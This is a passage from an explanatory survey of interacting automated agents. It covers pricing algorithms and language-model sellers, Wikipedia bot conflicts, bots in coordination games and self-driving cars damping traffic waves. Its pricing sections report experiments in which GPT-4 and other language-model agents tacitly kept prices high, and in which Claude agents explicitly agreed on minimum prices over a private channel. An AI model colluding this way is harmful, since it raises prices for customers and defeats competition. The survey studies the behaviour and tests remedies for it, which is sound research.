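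If the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better, a lone adopter should have gained as well. The slow rise in margins is also consistent with programs that learn. The results are good evidence that competition weakened, but only indirect evidence of how, because the data don't show what the programs were or whether they punished price cuts. Mistakes about who adopted the software and when would also make the comparison less reliable.

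In laboratory experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, Q-learning programs in small markets often colluded more than human sellers did, and markets that mixed people and programs were more collusive than purely human ones.

### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no such training, because the text it was trained on already includes a great deal about pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first paper to show experimentally that language-model agents can keep prices high without being instructed to. It used the same market as Calvano and colleagues but had a separate copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, set each firm's prices. In each of 300 periods, the agent received the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself the period before. The instructions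 did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

They compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent that its top priority was long-run profit. The first added that it should not take actions "which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions, but the first led to much higher prices, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the first version also answered that undercutting sells more, so the difference did not arise because the second version taught agents something new.

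The agents' wish to avoid price wars may be one reason they kept prices high. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The agent chose substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what drives its choices.

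The evidence that these agents punished each other's price cuts is weaker. In the study's figures, as reproduced by Garra, an agent with the first instructions followed a rival's 10-cent cut with an average cut of about 1 cent in the next period. The Q-learning programs cut their prices by about 13% in response to a cut of any size. The language models' prices seem to have stayed high more because the models predicted that cuts would start a price war than because price wars occurred.

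The behaviour also varies by model. Fish and colleagues found high prices again with the much newer GPT-5.2. Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, and found the same gap between the two sets of instructions but lower prices overall. With the first set, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the second.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a pricing game played by the company's Claude models. Between three and eight agents paid the same wholesale price for the goods they sold, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote to the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This was ordinary price-fixing rather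 than tacit collusion, because the agents agreed through messages.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see a public board that listed everyone's prices, and they matched each other to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competition also drives sellers to the same price, one close to cost, when they have identical costs and customers simply buy from the cheapest. The level of the matched prices would show which happened, but Anthropic reports neither that level nor the number of runs. The experiment shows convincingly that agents with a direct channel will use it to fix prices, but it at most suggests that agents without one will collude.

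### Is learning too slow to matter?

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, averaging about 850,000 at the midpoint of the settings they tried. If each period lasted an hour, which is about how often German petrol stations change their prices, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals.

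The programs' profits begin to rise long before their behaviour settles. Firms can also train programs in simulation before using them, but much of the benefit is lost at first when the programs face new partners. When Calvano and colleagues made such a switch, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The profit gain then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

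A better algorithm shortens the learning time further. Q-learning treats each price separately, so a bad result at 1.60 doesn't change its estimate for 1.61. Frick used soft actor-critic, a more modern method in which neural networks estimate the value of all prices together, so each result also changes the estimates for similar prices. These programs could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly changes, which is still slow. The learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the cases Frick tested.

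Slow learning was the strongest reason to regard algorithmic collusion as a laboratory curiosity, but that objection has little force against language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods, or less than two weeks at one price change an hour. Firms are now starting to use this kind of program, and Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

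### Is it collusion or a failure to learn?

Another objection is that the high prices come from the way Q-learning updates its table. Suppose a seller's program tries a low price a few times while its rival also happens to be charging a low price. Profits are poor, so the program lowers its estimate for the low price and rarely tries it again. If the rival later raises its price, undercutting would be profitable, but the estimate stays low because the program updates only the estimate for the price it charges. Both sellers can get stuck at high prices this way without any threat of punishment.

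Asker, Fershtman and Pakes traced high prices to this practice of updating one cell at a time, in simulations of programs that did not condition on past prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes their result alongside a formal proof that the problem disappears when programs update the estimates for all prices in every period. To do that, a program must work out what it would have earned at each price it did not charge, which requires some knowledge of demand. Abada and Lambin similarly attribute high prices to too little exploration, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025).

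Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference lies in how the programs explore. They argue that Asker and colleagues' programs explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random learn real collusion even if they update one cell at a time. The forced price cuts support this argument, because programs that had merely overlooked a profitable cut would have gained when forced to make it. But the critics are also right that settings matter. When Calvano and colleagues switched off random exploration and gave every cell a high starting value, so that the programs tried each price until its estimated value fell below another's, the programs ended up colluding almost perfectly.

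High prices that result from poor learning can still last a long time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that Q-learning programs without memory should return to competitive prices if they keep exploring. However, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the programs give more weight to the future, and customers pay the high prices in the meantime.

The reason a program keeps prices high matters most when choosing a remedy. Improving how the program learns will lower its prices if it has been overlooking profitable price cuts, but not if it has correctly learned that rivals punish price cuts. In that case, a better learner may only reach the same conclusion sooner.

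It is also unclear how often such programs would meet in practice. Most of the simulations pair two copies of one algorithm that start learning together, and real competitors are unlikely to be so well matched. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which competitive prices returned when programs faced new opponents, or when their exploration favoured low prices. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Timo Klein let two sellers change their prices in turn rather than at the same time. They still learned to collude when they had few prices to choose from. With more options, their prices increasingly moved in cycles but stayed above the competitive level on average. Language models may depend less on a matching opponent, since Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when the two firms used different pricing agents.

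### What a designer or marketplace can change

The most direct remedy is to change what the program maximises. Punishment does not deter a program that ignores future profits, and in the simulations a low discount factor removed most of the profit gain. But the seller chooses the objective and profits from the high price, so it has little reason to choose a short-sighted objective.

Garra tested interventions that an outside body could impose, using DeepSeek agents with the first set of instructions. Without intervention, the average price was 1.73. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 1.58. A penalty that grew as a seller kept its price above the competitive level lowered it to 1.51, close to the competitive 1.47, even though the agents saw only their reduced profits and not the rule. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47 had the largest effect,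 lowering the average to 1.33. Each version had only seven runs. The penalty also requires knowing the competitive price, which is easy to calculate in a simulation but very hard to establish in a real market.

Regulators could instead restrict which algorithms sellers may use. Some learning methods guarantee *no regret*, meaning that in the long run the seller does at least as well as it would have with the best single fixed price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys families of no-regret methods that provably reach the competitive equilibrium when they compete with each other, and presents a 2024 proposal by Hartline and colleagues to regulate pricing on this basis. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce because a regulator has to check which algorithm a firm really runs.

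Another option is to restrict the data that pricing programs can see. A program that cannot see its rivals' past prices cannot detect a price cut and punish it. A marketplace can limit some of this data. Amazon, for instance, has let sellers look up current and past prices with a simple query. It could stop offering the history, but customers need to see current prices, and a competitor's program can collect anything customers can see. In Anthropic's game, the public board was enough for the agents to match prices. Ignoring rivals altogether is also risky. Calvano and colleagues cite work showing that programs which leave competitors out of their demand estimates can underestimate how many customers they would lose at a high price, and so charge too much by mistake.

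Marketplaces have more power over which offers customers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices. The demand formula above shows why this could help. A seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.60 normally raises its profit from 32.3 to 35.5. If the marketplace then showed customers only the cheaper product, the seller's profit would rise to 49.9, making the gain from the cut more than five times as large.

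A simple rule may not be enough, because programs can learn to take turns at being the cheapest and share the profit over time. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations with Q-learning, larger improvements could require rules that considered sellers' past behaviour and treated sellers unequally. For example, if a seller keeps its favoured position for a while after a price cut, its rivals cannot punish it straight away. This seems the most promising remedy, since the marketplace can apply it without inspecting anybody's software. However, customers see fewer products, and the remedy doesn't work where sellers, such as petrol stations, don't share a marketplace.

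Developers can test a pricing program before release with the same forced price cut that revealed the punishments. A developer runs the program against copies of itself and against other pricing programs, waits for prices to settle, measures the profit gain, and then makes one program cut its price. If the others respond with a price war and the cut loses money, the program has learned to collude. With language models, the developer should repeat the test for each version of the instructions, because changing one sentence moved prices substantially in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Authorities could run the same tests on software they obtain in an investigation, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. A good result gives only limited reassurance, because each pair of programs learns its own way of coordinating and a firm cannot test against competitors' private software.

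### What US law requires

US competition law still depends mainly on whether competitors agreed, so programs that learn high prices independently are largely outside it. Newer state laws target software that competitors share. Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. The term covers algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. Neither law clearly covers two firms that each run their own learning program and only watch each other's public prices. Federal enforcers still expect firms to understand their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad, a senior Justice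 Department official for criminal antitrust enforcement, in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

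## Simple bots among people: Wikipedia and a colouring experiment

In this section, a *bot* is an agent that, like the two booksellers' pricing programs, follows fixed rules and does not learn from experience. Those programs worked for competing owners, whereas Wikipedia's bots all work for the same encyclopedia. They repair links, check spelling, undo vandalism and flag possible copyright violations. They usually make up less than 0.1% of a language edition's editors, but in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits.

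### Counting undone edits

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, studied how often these bots undid each other's work in 13 language editions of Wikipedia during the site's first ten years. They identified 1,549 bots and traced each one to its human owner. They measured disagreement by counting *reverts*, edits that restore an earlier version of a page. To find reverts, they computed a short code from the full text of a page after every edit. If the same code appeared again later, the page had returned to an earlier version. The method works in any language because nobody has to read the page.

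Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. The figure for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German. Reverts between bots were typically a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. On English Wikipedia, bots returned at least one revert in 46% of pairs, compared with 9% of human pairs. The study concluded that "benevolent bots that are designed to collaborate may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Taha Yasseri, who worked on the study, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that this was surprising because the bots shared a goal and did not compete.

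The 105 reverts are weak evidence of fighting, because bots edit far more than people do. On English Wikipedia, about 0.2% of bots' edits reverted another bot, whereas 7.9% of people's edits reverted another person. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that disagreements were a small part of the bots' activity and that most involved bots maintaining links between language editions. They believed the conflict had ended, because in 2013 many editions began to take these links from Wikidata, a shared database.

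### What the bots were doing

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, questioned whether a revert between bots counts as a disagreement. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports the site. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, then read page histories, approval requests and discussions to find out what the bots had been doing.

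In March 2013, for example, a bot called Addbot removed links to other languages from the text of English Wikipedia articles. Other bots had kept these links up to date for years, but Wikidata had made them redundant, and the community approved their removal. The earlier study's measure would count this as an enormous fight, because Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days.

A page about relations between Japan and the United States shows how two bots can revert each other while doing the same job. In July 2008, an editor replaced the hyphen in the article's title with a dash. The old title became a *redirect*, a page that sends readers on to another page. In February 2009, a second editor put spaces around the dash, so the old title led to a redirect that led to the article. Within five hours, a bot called Xqbot pointed the old title straight at the article. Seven months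 later, a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect in the same way. This restored the redirect's text from before Xqbot's edit, which counts as a revert. The two bots were running identical code, so either would have made both edits.

Other bots add a notice when an administrator locks a page, and different bots remove it when the lock expires. On another page, people and an anti-vandalism bot called ClueBot NG report suspected vandals, and other bots clear each report once an administrator has dealt with it. That page alone had 54,946 reverts between bots.

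To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker used more than 60 text patterns to sort the reverts by their *edit summaries*, the short notes that accompany each edit, and checked random samples by hand. Repairs to redirects and language links made up 95.8% of the 561,936 reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that real conflict accounted for at most 4%, and probably about 0.5%.

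### Which reading the evidence supports

The two studies seem to disagree about how often bots revert each other in return because they counted differently. Geiger and Halfaker looked for a return revert on the same page, and found none from the bot whose edit was undone for 93.9% of reverts in articles. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at each pair of bots across all pages. Suppose that bots A and B both repair links on thousands of pages. On one page A happens to undo B's edit, and a year later, on another page, B undoes one of A's. Tsvetkova and colleagues' method counts the pair as mutual even though the bots never reverted each other on the same page.

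The evidence on how often bots fight clearly favours Geiger and Halfaker. Even if every answered revert were part of a fight, fights would account for only 6% of reverts between bots in articles. All reverts between bots made up only 0.5 to 1% of the bots' edits to articles. Combining these shares with Geiger and Halfaker's two estimates of real conflict gives between 25 and 400 conflict edits per million bot edits to articles.

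Their estimates have weaknesses. Counting by pairs misses exchanges in which a third bot responds. Edit summaries describe what the owner meant the bot to do, which may differ from what it did. The later data also include the large clean-up of 2013, which increased the share of routine work. On English Wikipedia, reverts between bots in articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013. These weaknesses are far too small to support the picture of bots in constant conflict, but Tsvetkova and colleagues were right that well-meant bots can undo each other's work for years.

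### When bots really did fight

Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that named the target page twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot looked for such links and shortened them, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. The two bots reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone raised the problem on a discussion page and the developer fixed it. As with the booksellers, each rule worked well alone but caused trouble when combined with the other. But the links only alternated between two forms, so the problem didn't grow the way the book's price did.

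A programming error caused a more intense fight in July 2016. Cyberbot II was supposed to add an archived copy to references whose links no longer worked, but it deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times over 15 articles, including 41 times in four days on one article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Throughout, Cyberbot II's edit summaries described its edits as rescuing sources. When editors complained, its owner switched it off, fixed the error and explained what had gone wrong.

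People can also start a fight by giving two bots inconsistent instructions. In August 2009 editors agreed to rename a category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new name, but forgot to remove a redirect from the new name to the old one. RussBot followed the redirect and moved the articles back. RussBot's owner noticed, removed the redirect, and suggested that Cydebot check for this problem in future.

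The longest argument was between people. Mathbot also linked to redirects, which site guidelines discouraged but mathematics editors found useful, so other bots kept changing the links. Editors debated this for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing to keep two separate sets of lists. Changing either program would have been easy, but the editors first had to decide what they wanted the lists to be.

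### The rules for running a bot

On English Wikipedia, the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of developers and other editors, must approve a bot for a specific task before the bot may edit articles. Addbot's owner, Adam Shoreland, applied in February 2013 and described how the bot would check Wikidata before it removed a link. The committee approved the task within two days. Shoreland also got approval from other language editions and set up a public page that showed where and when the bot would run. Anyone could read the bot's source code.

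Further rules apply once a bot is running. It edits from its own account, usually with "bot" in the name, and its edit summaries must describe its task. It usually has to wait ten seconds between edits, or five if it fights vandalism. An ordinary bot can therefore make at most 360 edits in an hour, which limits the damage before somebody notices a fault. The owner must respond to complaints, and the committee can withdraw approval if the owner does not. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. (A later section covers similar rules for language-model agents in organisations.)

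Approval did not prevent the worst fight, because Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT had both been approved for their tasks. A committee that examines one task at a time may not foresee how a new bot will interact with existing ones, and it cannot foresee a programming error. The rules worked better after something had gone wrong, because editors could see what each bot had done, find its owner and stop the bot. In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, editors had already found and resolved the problem. But they had to notice it first, and the conflict over link style lasted two and a half years, probably because it made no difference to readers.

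Wikipedia also has several bots for some jobs. Many bots fix redirects independently, and any of them can fix a given page, so the work can continue if one stops. This protection is only partial because many of these bots run the same code and would share any error in it. The rules also do little for newcomers. An anti-vandalism bot may undo their first edit, and they may not realise that a bot did it.

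### Twenty players and three colours

Wikipedia's records show what bots did, but not how the same people would have behaved without them. Testing that requires adding bots to some groups and not others. Shirado and Christakis (2017) did this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruiting 4,000 people online for 230 games. Each game placed 20 players in a network, and each player chose green, orange or purple. The group succeeded when no two connected players had the same colour. Nearby radio stations face a similar problem when choosing frequencies.

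Players saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours, and could change colour at any time within the five-minute limit. Everyone received $2, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as time passed and disappeared if the group failed. All players therefore wanted the same outcome, which made this a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma. The number of possible solutions ranged from 6 to 13,824, depending on the network.

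In most games, three bots replaced three of the people, and the players did not know this. According to Shirado and Christakis's supplement, each bot made a decision every 1.5 seconds by the following rule:

1. With a probability called the noise level, pick one of the three colours at random.
2. Otherwise, keep the current colour if no other colour is less common among the neighbours.
3. If another colour is less common, switch to the least common one.

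The noise level was 0, 10 or 30%. A random pick can land on the current colour, so a bot with 10% noise changed colour at random in about 6.7% of its decisions, or about once every 22 seconds. The bots occupied either the three positions with the most neighbours, the three with the fewest, or three random positions. The experiment ran 20 games for each of the nine combinations of noise level and position, and 30 games without bots.

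### How one random move frees a stuck group

A network of four players is enough to show how a group gets stuck. Call the players A, B, C and D, and suppose every pair is connected except C and D.

| | A | B | C | D | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | green | green | orange | purple | A and B |
| A switches at random | **orange** | green | orange | purple | A and C |
| C responds | orange | green | **purple** | purple | none |

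At first, A has one green, one orange and one purple neighbour, so any colour it picks would clash with one neighbour and it has no reason to change. B is in the same position. C and D have only green neighbours, so they have no clashes and no reason to change either. If all four follow the bots' rule without noise, the clash between A and B will last forever. C and D must have the same colour in any solution, but they cannot see each other.

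When A switches to orange at random, A is no better off, because it now clashes with C instead of B. But C now has one orange and one green neighbour, so C switches to purple and the group has solved the problem. If A had switched to purple instead, D would have switched to orange, with the same result. Two of the three colours A might pick at random therefore lead to a solution.

This happened to real players too. In one game without bots, after 105 seconds, no player could reduce their own clashes by changing colour, yet one clash remained. The group solved the problem only after some players chose colours that seemed wrong based on what they could see.

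### Why a little noise helped and more did not

The table gives the median solution time, with the share of games solved in brackets. Unsolved games count as 300 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 170.6 s (60%) | 103.1 s (85%) | 298.1 s (50%) |
| Random | 300.0 s (45%) | 269.1 s (55%) | 297.3 s (50%) |
| Fewest neighbours | 267.2 s (50%) | 159.3 s (65%) | 70.6 s (70%) |

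Groups without bots had a median time of 232.4 seconds and solved 67% of their games. Placing bots with 10% noise in the best-connected positions cut the median by 55.6%, and this was the only combination of noise and position that differed significantly from groups without bots. Groups with 30%-noise bots in positions with few neighbours had an even lower median, but six of those 20 groups never finished, and their difference from groups without bots could easily be due to chance.

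The main result is also less certain than the 55.6% figure makes it look. If the bots made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. A strict correction for nine comparisons requires that probability to be below about 0.56%. It falls to 0.5%, just under the threshold, when the analysis accounts for the number of solutions each network had. This is reasonable evidence for an effect, but 20 games are too few to measure its size precisely.

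More noise did not help, perhaps because noisier bots create new clashes before people can resolve the old ones. With three bots at 10% noise, the chance that none of them picks at random in a given 1.5-second step is 0.9³, or 73%. At 30% noise, it is 0.7³, or 34%. If the other players needed five undisturbed steps in a row to clear up the remaining clashes, they would get them about 21% of the time at 10% noise, but only 0.5% of the time at 30%.

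People's behaviour in the experiment fits this account. Well-connected bots without noise reduced the number of clashes, but they made people less willing to experiment, and the clashes that nobody could resolve lasted longer. Bots with 30% noise shortened those deadlocks but increased the number of clashes. Only the bots with 10% noise reduced both the number of clashes and the length of the deadlocks, even between people who had no bot as a neighbour. The bots helped most in networks with few solutions.

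Shirado and Christakis also tried fixing the colours of the three best-connected positions to match a known solution. Those groups took a median of 133.1 seconds and did not differ significantly from groups with the 10% bots. But choosing the fixed colours requires solving the whole network in advance, while the bots needed only their neighbours' colours.

People were less satisfied with neighbours that made random moves and preferred bots that made none. A designer who chose between these bots by people's ratings would have picked a version that helped the group less. Making bots more human does not necessarily help either. The 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues describes a group-formation game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted more slowly than people, and mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

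### Bots that suggest whom to connect with

Random moves help when a group wants to agree but is stuck, though they do not remove the temptation to act selfishly in a social dilemma. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested whether bots could help in such dilemmas by changing who was connected to whom.

Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds. In each round, a player could cooperate by paying 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or defect by paying nothing and giving nothing. A player with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, earns 3 × 10 − 5 × 5 = 5 cents by cooperating and 30 cents by defecting. After each round, a few players could make or break a connection, knowing what the other person had just done.

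In most versions, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. Some bots suggested a change to that person's connections, which the person could accept or refuse. The table shows the average share of people who cooperated, over eight groups in each version.

| What the bots suggested | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New connections to people who cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
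| Cutting connections to people who defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators failed because a new connection between a defector and a cooperator earns the defector 10 cents a round and costs the cooperator 5. Cutting that connection reverses both effects. If the cooperator in the example drops one of the two defecting neighbours, the cooperator's earnings rise from 5 to 10 cents, and the defector loses 10. Defecting still pays more in any single round, but a defector now risks losing the cooperating neighbours who make defecting profitable.

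Some of the benefit came from more opportunities to change connections, since the suggestions raised the share of pairs that could change in a round from 5% to 16%. Random suggestions also raised this share, but they only prevented cooperation from falling. The further rise in cooperation therefore depended on which connections the bots suggested cutting.

In a second experiment, a single bot with five connections also raised cooperation among 16 people. It cut ties with neighbours who defected and formed ties with people who cooperated. It then suggested that its cooperating neighbours drop any defectors they were connected to. Once they had none left, it suggested that they connect to more cooperators. Later in the game, more than half of its suggestions were for new connections. This advice had failed when bots gave it from the start, but new connections are much safer once cooperators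 have separated from defectors.

Shirado and Christakis call cutting people off in this way decentralised ostracism. In the game, people soon formed new connections, and the number of connections had recovered by the last round. Exclusion could do more harm in a real community, and Shirado and Christakis warn that tightly connected groups may become echo chambers.

### When a good example is not enough

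The 2020 experiment also tested bots that always cooperated and bots that played tit for tat, copying what their human neighbour did in the previous round. Neither did much to stop the decline in cooperation. A bot that always cooperated gave its neighbour 10 cents a round regardless of what the neighbour did, so it gave no reason to cooperate in return. A tit-for-tat bot did give a reason, but it was only one of five or six neighbours on average, and a player had to make the same choice towards all of them.

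Other studies have had mixed results. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an experiment in which a few hidden cooperative bots did increase cooperation, especially when they were spread across the network and each dealt with different people. People often waited for somebody else to cooperate first, so a single example could help. But people who saw many cooperators became more likely to exploit them, which may be why concentrating the bots around the same people worked less well. Cooperative bots have done better in computer simulations, particularly when the simulated people readily imitate their neighbours. Real people may imitate less, so the simulations are weak evidence of how such bots would work in practice.

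### Does it matter whether people know?

Most of these experiments hid the bots, which would often be unacceptable outside a laboratory. Shirado and Christakis repeated the colouring game with 340 new players, the same 20 networks and a label identifying each bot. The solution time rose from 103.1 to 153.4 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 games of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real slowdown. Players also reacted to the labels in different ways. One tried to work more with the humans, while another kept changing colour so that the bots could resolve clashes with their other neighbours.

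The bots that suggested cutting connections to defectors still helped when people knew from labels which suggestions came from a bot. This test used the version with 16 bots, so it does not show whether a single labelled bot would work as well.

Disclosure seems to matter more when a bot relies on people to return its cooperation, as in the 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues described earlier. Tsvetkova and colleagues give two more examples. In one study, groups with identifiable cooperative bots did no better than groups of people alone. In another, people knew that some players were bots but not which ones. The bots' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but the network as a whole did not improve significantly.

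One explanation is that a player can benefit from a random colour change, or from a suggestion to drop a defector, without feeling obliged to the bot, whereas a cooperative bot depends on players feeling obliged to it. This is a guess, because no single experiment has compared these kinds of bot with and without labels. Hiding that a cooperative bot is a bot might make it more effective, but on Wikipedia it would also make it harder for editors to find the owner when something goes wrong.

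## Self-driving cars in human traffic

On a crowded road, as in the colouring game, one machine with a simple rule can help people solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. But a rule that is sensible for one car can cause trouble when hundreds of cars follow it at once.

### How a jam forms without an obstacle

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published an experiment in which 22 people drove round a circular track 230 metres long. The track had no junctions, lane changes or obstacles, and the researchers asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, then a cluster of slow and stopped cars formed and moved round the track against the direction of travel. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) credits this as the first experiment to show that such waves can form without a bottleneck.

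The wave comes from the way drivers follow each other. The speeds below are invented for illustration.

1. Cars follow each other at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h), and one driver briefly slows to 7.
2. The next driver reacts a second later, when the gap between them has already shrunk by a metre.
3. Slowing to 7 would only stop the gap from shrinking further. To regain the lost metre, this driver has to go slower than the car in front for a while, for example at 6.8 for five seconds.
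4. The third driver now sees a drop of 1.2 metres per second instead of 1, also reacts late, and slows down even more.
5. Further back, a car stops completely. Cars keep joining the back of the queue while others leave the front, so the jam moves backwards although every car moves forwards.

If each driver slows down 20% more than the driver ahead, the twelfth driver behind the first has to stop. In light traffic, a driver can let the gap shrink a little and slow down less than the car in front, so the disturbance fades. As with the two booksellers' prices, the outcome depends on whether the factor at each step is above or below 1, and crowding pushes it above 1.

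### One steady car

Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment in Arizona on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. They told drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth out the waves on purpose. One car could control its own speed while a person steered. The other drivers knew it would switch between human and automatic control, but not when.

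In the first of three experiments, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. The researchers then switched on a rule they call FollowerStopper. An observer outside the car sets a desired speed, and the car drives at exactly that speed unless the gap in front is too short. Three limits determine what counts as too short:

limit = a + c² / (2d)

Here c is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, or 0 if the gap is not shrinking. The values of a are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres, and the matching values of d, which act as braking rates, are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres per second squared. If the desired speed is 7.5 metres per second and the car ahead is travelling at 4.5, the closing speed is 3 metres per second and the limits are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. When the gap is above 15 metres, the car drives at 7.5 metres per second. As the gap shrinks from 15 to 9.75 metres, the car gradually slows to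 the speed of the car ahead, so its speed is about 5.8 metres per second when the gap is 12 metres. Between 9.75 and 7.5 metres, it slows towards a stop.

When the car ahead speeds away after a wave, the controlled car does not accelerate to keep up, so a gap opens. When the car ahead next slows down, the gap closes, so the controlled car barely has to brake and the driver behind it sees an almost steady speed. On a ring, every wave has to pass this car on each circuit.

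The table follows the first experiment from the start of the wave. Braking counts hard braking events.

| Phase | Braking per car per km | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 8.58 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| Desired speed 6.5 m/s | 3.45 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
| 7.0 m/s | 0.21 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
| 7.5 m/s | 0.12 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
| 8.0 m/s | 2.50 | 17.7 | 1,952 |
| 7.5 m/s again | 0.31 | 16.7 | 1,938 |
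| Control off | 2.95 | 17.4 | 2,133 |

At the best setting, hard braking almost disappeared and fuel use fell by 42.5%. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it repeatedly caught up and had to brake, and the wave returned. The rule therefore depends on a good estimate of the average speed.

The evidence for smoother driving is strong, because the wave faded while the control was on and came back when it ended. The evidence that more cars get through is weaker, since the highest flow came after the researchers had switched the control off, probably because the new wave had not yet reached full strength.

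In the second experiment, a trained person drove the same car manually at a speed that an observer specified. Hard braking still fell by 76% and fuel use by 22%, so the benefit came from how the car was driven, not from automation. In the third, the car calculated its target speed without an observer. The target was its own average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, plus up to 1 metre per second when the gap was large. This is a form of negative feedback. Hard braking fell by 74% and fuel use by 28%, but a second wave formed before the car damped it, and the number of cars per hour fell by 2.5%. Traffic also remained worse than before the wave, with fuel use at 20.9 litres per 100 km compared with 17.7.

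### From the ring to the motorway

A self-driving car can smooth traffic more easily on a single-lane road because nobody can overtake. On a motorway, the gap in front of a car holding a steady speed encourages other drivers to cut in, which can start new stop-and-go waves. Stern and colleagues recognised this problem and called for tests on roads with several lanes.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on the I-24 motorway near Nashville, part of a trial with 100 automated vehicles. In the test, a single vehicle drove differently in one of the four lanes. A monitoring system that could follow every vehicle on the road showed that speeds around it oscillated less and differed less between vehicles.

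This is good evidence that damping can work despite lane changes and with drivers who have had no instructions. The result concerns only one of the 100 vehicles, so it does not establish what they achieve together. Causes are also harder to identify on an open road, where traffic changes from minute to minute regardless, than on a ring, where researchers can turn the control off and watch the wave return.

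### A noisy car park and a power cut

The smoothing car was alone among human drivers, but Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, runs large fleets whose cars often meet each other. In 2024 its cars kept honking at each other at night in a San Francisco car park where they waited between trips. Waymo had programmed them to honk when another car reversed towards them, which helps prevent minor collisions in ordinary streets. In a car park full of Waymos, cars reversed towards each other all the time, and the company had to change the software.

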